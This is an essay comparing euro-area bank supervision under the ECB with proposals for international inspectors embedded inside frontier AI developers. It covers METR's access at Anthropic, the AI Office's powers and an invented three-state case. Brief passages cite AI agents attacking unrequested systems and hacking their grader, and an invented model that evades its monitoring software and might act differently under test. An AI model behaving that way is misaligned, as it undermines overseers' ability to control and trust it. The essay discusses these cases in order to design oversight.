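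The German results point to the second explanation. National supervisors had accepted lower risk weights from larger banks, but they treated banks with high losses the same as banks with low ones. Haselmann and colleagues call this self-interest, but they inferred the motive from the banks' size and did not observe any lobbying or job offers. Large banks may simply have been better at getting complicated models past an overworked supervisor.

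Other studies don't fully agree. Repullo reports that the American research found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banks. Altavilla and colleagues found stronger effects at very large banks, such as those with more than €300 billion of assets, but not at the largest bank in each country. If national supervisors had mainly favoured powerful local banks, the largest bank in a small country should have changed its behaviour more than other banks when it lost its national supervisor.

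Altavilla and colleagues also found that ECB supervision reduced risky lending most in countries with weak public institutions, as measured by World Bank indicators. Once they took this into account, the severity of a country's debt crisis made no clear difference. Central supervision may therefore help most where national authorities are generally weak, whatever the state of the economy. This would also explain why the ECB still depends on how well a national supervisor works, since moving decisions to the ECB doesn't make a weak authority a good source of information.

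### Why higher capital ratios prove little

The CET1 ratio of the large euro area banks rose from 11.1% in 2013 to 16.0% in 2024. Their bad loans fell from more than €1 trillion at the end of 2014 to about €350 billion ten years later. Banks are clearly better able to absorb losses, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to the ECB.

New EU capital rules applied to all banks from January 2014 and would have done so without the SSM. The recovery from the debt crisis helped borrowers repay, and low interest rates made debts easier to carry. Italy and Greece made it easier for banks to sell bad loans by guaranteeing part of the securities created in those sales. ECB supervisors also pushed banks to deal with bad loans, but they did so in the same years, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest.

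The capital ratio can also rise without the bank becoming safer. Banks must leave various items out of their capital because these would not absorb losses in a crisis. If Tauern found a lenient way to count €600 million of such items, its ratio would rise from 12.5% to 13.5% without any new money. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, found that when European authorities required higher ratios in 2011, banks partly met the requirement by using discretion over what counted as capital.

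Strict supervision can even lower a bank's capital ratio. If inspectors made Tauern increase its risk weights by 15%, its risk-weighted assets would rise from €60 billion to €69 billion and its ratio would fall from 12.5% to 10.9%, with no change in its capital or loans. This happened on a large scale between 2016 and 2021, when the ECB's review of banks' internal models added about €275 billion to their risk-weighted assets. Anyone who judged supervisors by the capital ratio alone would have counted this against them.

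Comparisons of government debt before and after 2014 are similarly hard to interpret. Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez (2023) found that governments had better credit ratings after their largest banks moved to the ECB, and they attribute this to more stable banks and credit. This is what leaders hoped for in 2012. But government finances were also recovering from the debt crisis, and the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015. Both could have improved ratings even under national supervision.

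The credit-register studies are less affected by this problem, because both groups of banks faced the same economy and interest rates. But they measure risk weights and lending, and none shows that ECB supervision prevents bank failures, which are too rare for a reliable comparison.

### What official reviewers concluded

The European Court of Auditors' 2023 audit of credit risk supervision covered ten banks with many bad loans. The auditors found that the ECB had stepped up its work on bad loans and that its assessments were generally good, but that it did not always act firmly on what it found. It was slow to escalate when a bank failed to fix persistent weaknesses. It also did not raise capital requirements in proportion to risk, and for the riskiest banks it tended to set them in the lower part of the range its own method allowed.

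Suppose, for example, that the method allows a Pillar 2 requirement of 2% to 3% for a bank with a middling score and 2.5% to 4% for a bank with a poor one. The ECB could then set 2.8% for the first bank and 2.5% for the second, following its method in both cases but requiring less extra capital from the weaker bank.

The ECB accepted most of the recommendations at least in part, but defended its use of judgement in setting requirements. That defence is reasonable, because a score can't capture everything about a bank. A supervisor might also hesitate to demand much more capital from a bank that has no way to raise it. But judgement should sometimes lead to a figure at the upper end of the range. If it nearly always leads to a lower one for the weakest banks, it looks like the same reluctance to be strict with weak banks that governments had hoped to end by moving supervision to the ECB.

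The auditors' findings are consistent with the German study, because the ECB can be stricter than the German supervisors were and still less strict than its own method suggests. The auditors did not compare the ECB with its predecessors, and their sample of ten banks, chosen for their bad loans, can't represent the more than one hundred that the ECB supervises. But they showed that a central supervisor can also hesitate to act, which the models by Carletti and colleagues and by Repullo largely leave out.

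The European Commission's 2023 review of the SSM was more favourable, concluding that the system worked well overall and that the ECB had become an established supervisor. The SSM Regulation calls for a review every three years, but the previous one dated from 2017. The Commission had proposed the system, so its approval carries less weight than an outsider's. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which regularly examines its members' financial systems, also reached a broadly positive verdict in 2025 and found euro area banks resilient to severe shocks. IMF staff have more distance from the ECB and can compare it with supervisors around the world. But such an assessment mainly checks whether a supervisor has suitable powers and methods and whether banks are strong today. It can't show how strong they would have been under national supervisors.

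In 2025 the ECB began to develop a framework for measuring its effectiveness. The framework faces the same difficulty, because banks would have fixed some of their weaknesses anyway. The ECB would learn more by comparing banks that received a particular supervisory measure with similar banks that didn't. Its records may already contain such cases, since it turned down some inspection requests in 2015 only because it lacked staff. If the banks that missed an inspection for that reason later reported larger losses than similar banks that had one, the ECB would have good evidence that its inspections work.

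## Applying the design to AI developers in several states

Several governments and AI companies now want outsiders to examine the most capable AI models from inside the firms that build them. If those outsiders came from several states, supervisors from different countries would need to see the secrets of competing firms, a problem the SSM also faces.

Testing finished models isn't enough if the danger arises while a developer is still building them or using them internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. To catch such behaviour early, an overseer would need access to internal models, training methods and incident records.

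A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would value the same material. An inspector could pass a developer's methods to a firm in their own country, or overlook a problem because the developer's government wanted it overlooked. If the overseer could stop any developer from using its best model, whoever controlled the overseer would have great power over the technology.

### Who wants such a body

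Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, proposes to start by placing evaluators inside each leading developer, with nearly the same access as its employees. He cites supervisors embedded in banks as a precedent. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators, audits and limits on how far AI may speed up its own development.

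Amodei has a commercial interest in the design of any such rules. The first essay also argues that developers could slow down without giving up the American lead in AI. Other governments may not want to send inspectors to help preserve that lead.

Other proposals come from political leaders. On 22 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also wanted countries to share incident reports (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). A week earlier, a candidate for UN secretary-general had called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The current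 secretary-general, António Guterres, asked on 23 November for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year.

The United States has so far preferred voluntary commitments. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on 29 September that includes independent audits, and Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation to companies to police themselves. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and government would settle on something like FINRA, a private body that oversees American brokers. The industry is divided. The heads of Nvidia and Meta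 want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts the buffers, stress tests and coordinated crisis responses that financial regulators introduced after 2008. It focuses on risks that build up inside several developers at once, which an inspector at one firm might miss.

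### What outsiders can see in late 2026

| Who looks | Basis for access | What they can see | Can they give orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | EU law | Documents, models and source code | Yes, for the EU market |
| Government AI security institutes | Mostly agreements with developers | Models, for testing | Generally not |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Internal tools and information | No |

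The AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) confirms. Legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but not these powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how they escalate:

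1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand technical documents and other information.
2. If that isn't enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alarm, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give access, including to source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market.

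The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice, which gives the talks a starting point. But the Commission's AI Office has no standing team inside a developer, and withdrawing a model from the EU market wouldn't stop its developer from using it in California. Because the office is part of the Commission, it also lacks the ECB's legal protection against political instructions. Christoph considers the office badly understaffed and cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The ECB had 330 staff for its share of the supervisory teams on the day it began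 supervising banks.

Government institutes have more technical experience but depend on cooperation. In late 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that resembles a supervisory college and is developing shared evaluation methods.

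METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the deepest access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. So competitors will sometimes give the same outsider access to their models, at least when all of them are American and take part voluntarily.

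The terms of access have varied. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

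Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced wider access on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can still redact some information, such as customer data and model architectures. Syzov's Ukrainian report on the arrangement (2026) explains that METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified.

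METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

That is a credible reason, but the redactions leave METR weaker than a bank supervisor. The ECB also keeps secret its evidence about Tauern, the invented Austrian bank, but it can act on that evidence by raising the bank's capital requirement. METR can only inform the public and try to persuade Anthropic, so every redaction weakens its main way of applying pressure.

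Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Gyges wrote a month before the October announcement, but the last objection still holds because METR's access depends on the company's consent. A law could fix that. Fixing the other two problems would take money and strict rules on conflicts of interest.

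### Mixed teams inside technology firms

Official teams from several countries already examine technology firms, because many banks rent their computing from the same few providers. Under DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets oversee the most critical of these providers. By November 2025 they had selected 19, according to PwC Legal (2026), including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The oversight covers only services to financial firms.

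Each provider has its own joint examination team, led by a coordinator from the EU authorities, as the insurance authority EIOPA explains. The other members come from the EU authorities, the supervisors of the provider's financial customers and cybersecurity authorities. They remain employees of the authority that sent them and may serve on several teams, under a regulation in the Official Journal of the EU (2025). The SSM staffs its teams the same way, with the same risk of divided loyalties.

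The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) and the law itself set out how a case develops:

1. The overseers assess the provider's risks each year and send it a plan of their main activities.
2. The team monitors the provider, requests information and, if necessary, inspects its premises.
3. The overseers recommend changes.
4. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't follow them.
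5. If it refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using the service.

The overseers can impose daily penalty payments on a provider that withholds information or blocks an inspection. The payments can be up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for at most six months. For a provider with turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the maximum is €1 million a day. The overseers cannot impose these payments for rejecting a recommendation. Their main leverage is over the provider's customers, because supervisors can already give those customers orders.

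DORA also bars banks from using a critical provider from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. Inspectors can visit the provider's premises abroad only if it consents and the authority there does not object. Before the EU authorities sign a cooperation agreement with a foreign authority, they check that its secrecy rules are equivalent to their own, and two British authorities have passed this check.

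An AI overseer could copy much of this. Few governments would let foreign officials give binding orders to their leading developers, but they might accept recommendations from them, backed by the threat that other countries' banks and hospitals would stop using the model. The teams have existed for only about a year, so there is little evidence yet of whether this kind of threat changes what providers do.

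### What the SSM's features would contribute

A **threshold for direct oversight** would stop a government from exempting a favoured developer. The AI Act already has a threshold, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk: 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold.

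Better methods reduce the computing needed to build a model of a given capability, so computing is a less stable measure than a bank's assets. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stay far below the threshold. The overseer would have to revise the threshold often. It would also need a power like the ECB's to take over supervision of a smaller firm.

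Mixed teams would make it harder for one state to hide a problem at its own developer. Each team's coordinator should come from a country other than the developer's, and the post should rotate, as in the SSM. States would also have to commit to a fixed number of staff from the beginning. The SSM did not settle this, and its teams were short of staff for years as a result. The shortage could be worse here, because AI developers pay specialists far more than most public authorities can. Long bans on staff moving to a competing developer would protect secrets but make recruitment even harder.

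With one vote per state, the countries with the largest developers could not control the overseer, but they could refuse to join. Germany accepted the same vote as Malta in a union that already bound both in many other ways. The United States has no similar reason to accept the same vote as a country without a leading developer. Weighting votes by the size of each country's AI industry might persuade it to join, but would give the most power to the governments with the largest AI industries to protect.

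The ECB has to keep supervision apart from monetary policy. The same separation of functions at an AI overseer would mean keeping safety inspections apart from industrial policy, military purchasing and espionage. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a cautionary example because it both promotes nuclear energy and inspects it. An AI overseer should not build models or keep copies of the ones it inspects. It would also need strict limits on sharing information in emergencies, since the ECB's exception for the war in Ukraine stayed in force for almost two years, and possibly longer.

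**Confidential parliamentary scrutiny** would help keep the overseer accountable. No parliament represents all the states that might take part, so national parliaments would have to send members to a joint committee with access to secret files. The committee would also need auditors with the right to read individual case files, a right the EU's auditors lacked in 2016. Old files could become public after a fixed period, which might be shorter than for banks if training methods become outdated quickly.

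If developers had to pay fees, the overseer would not depend on their voluntary payments or on one government's budget. The fees should rise with a developer's size and risk, as the ECB's do for banks. But the cost of complying does not fall in proportion to a firm's size. If preparing for inspections cost every developer €5 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a firm with revenue of €100 million and 0.05% for one with €10 billion. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over advanced AI, suggests reducing small firms' disadvantage through shared services and requirements that depend on capability.

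### An invented case: three states and five developers

In this invented example, the states of Estmark, Ravenia and Tolland create a joint overseer. It directly oversees every developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and the largest developer in each state even if it falls below that threshold.

| Developer | Home state | Largest training run (operations) | Overseen by |
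|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Estmark | 8 × 10²⁶ | Joint overseer |
| Merrow | Estmark | 5 × 10²⁶ | Joint overseer |
| Quill | Estmark | 6 × 10²⁵ | Estmark's authority |
| Osprey | Ravenia | 2 × 10²⁶ | Joint overseer |
| Pike | Tolland | 3 × 10²⁵ | Joint overseer |

The team for Larch has 12 members. The coordinator, who is from Tolland, and three technical specialists work for the joint overseer. Estmark's authority, which is Larch's home authority, sends four people, Ravenia's sends three and Tolland's sends one. The home authority's share is a third of the team, far less than the 70% or more that was typical for the largest banks in the SSM.

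All 12 team members can read test results and incident reports. Only the coordinator and the specialists may see how Larch trains its models, and only on Larch's own computers. This makes it harder for a Ravenian member to take the methods home to Osprey, but most of the team has to trust four colleagues about the training.

Larch has started to use a new model internally to write training code. In 200 tests, the team tempts the model to evade its monitoring software, and the model does so in six. Larch objects that six cases prove nothing and that the tests are artificial. The first objection is wrong because, if the tests are independent and representative, six cases in 200 mean that the true rate is probably between about 1% and 6%. The team drafts an order that bars the model from the training code until Larch shows that the rate is below 1%.

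Showing this with 95% confidence would require the model to pass 299 tests in a row. If its true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing them all would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Larch's second objection is more serious and also applies to the new tests. A model that recognises a test might pass all 299 and still evade the monitor in ordinary use.

The order goes to a board of five, made up of a chair and a deputy from the overseer and one member for each state. Ravenia, Tolland and the chair vote for it, and Estmark and the deputy vote against. Larch complains that Ravenia wants to help Osprey. The board could exclude every state that has a competing developer, but then no state could vote. The board would do better to apply the same test and restriction to Osprey and every other developer it oversees, so that Ravenia can't impose a standard on Larch that doesn't apply to its own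 firm.

Estmark's government then refuses to enforce the order because its army depends on the model. The overseer has no police, but Ravenia and Tolland can ban Larch's products. Larch earns €20 billion a year, €6 billion of it in those two states. Complying is the better choice for Larch if the delays would cost it €2 billion, but not if they would let a competitor outside the three states overtake it and cost it €10 billion. The order is therefore more likely to work if the participating states are large markets and few strong competitors are outside them.

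### Where the comparison with banks fails

Estmark's refusal would be harder to sustain in the EU. SSM members share legislators who can pass laws that apply directly in every member state and a court that can rule on disputes, although Germany's constitutional court has challenged the EU court's view. No legislature or court has comparable authority over the United States and China. *Who Can Say No?* concludes that the comparison with bank supervisors does not hold across borders.

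The leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Relations between them are poor, and the divide is widening (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Euro area governments accepted a common supervisor partly because some of them needed money and others wanted control before providing it. The United States and China have no such bargain to make. Both have an interest in avoiding a disaster caused by the other's developers, but each may fear that it would reveal more through inspections than it learned.

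Military use makes this worse. A bank's loan book rarely contains state secrets, but an army or intelligence service may use the same AI model as an ordinary company. If the overseer can't inspect military work, a developer could move its riskiest projects into that work. But governments have a strong reason not to join the system if the overseer can inspect it.

Bank supervisors also have a common measure of safety, the capital ratio. It has many flaws, but supervisors in Vienna and Madrid can calculate it in roughly the same way and order a bank to raise it. AI has no equivalent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that could speed up AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Even with access to the same internal evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret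 much of it. A model might also perform better because it is being inspected, a problem that supervisors don't face with loans.

Another difference is how quickly an assessment can go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Bank inspections once took a similar time to produce a follow-up letter. A bank's loans may not change much in 16 weeks, but an AI developer could have replaced its model by then.

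Supervision hasn't been proven to work even for banks. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) examines whether it does, after three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred in spring 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review of one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Giving supervisors inside access can therefore fail if nobody acts on what they find.

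### Starting with the states that are willing

Supporters of international oversight can reply that national bank supervisors had shared information in colleges for years before governments gave the ECB power over their banks. A college of AI supervisors could likewise begin with common test methods, incident reports and joint visits to developers that agree to them. Members would keep their own powers, so they wouldn't need a common court or a vote on each other's firms.

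But as the Fortis case showed, sharing information doesn't make supervisors agree. An AI college would probably work well for routine tests and badly in a crisis in which members' interests conflicted. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which test results would lead each of them to restrict a model, much as having a basis for sharing the cost helped three governments support Dexia.

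Supervision could also start with contracts. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. This arrangement could apply across borders sooner than a treaty could, and it would let supervisors gain experience while legislators write the law. The paper accepts that contracts will bind only willing developers and that the most powerful systems will eventually need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

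A group of willing states without the United States or China would have few leading developers to inspect. Its power would come from controlling access to its markets, as the EU's already does under the AI Act and DORA. States with similar laws could pool their inspectors and act together, which would make it more expensive for a developer to leave. They could also let other states join later through an arrangement like the SSM's close cooperation, after checking the new members' secrecy rules.

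This would still leave out models that a developer never sells abroad. For those, direct contact between the governments concerned may be the only realistic start. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes this in his second essay. A hotline doesn't give either government access to the other's developers, but it doesn't require them to reveal secrets before something goes wrong.
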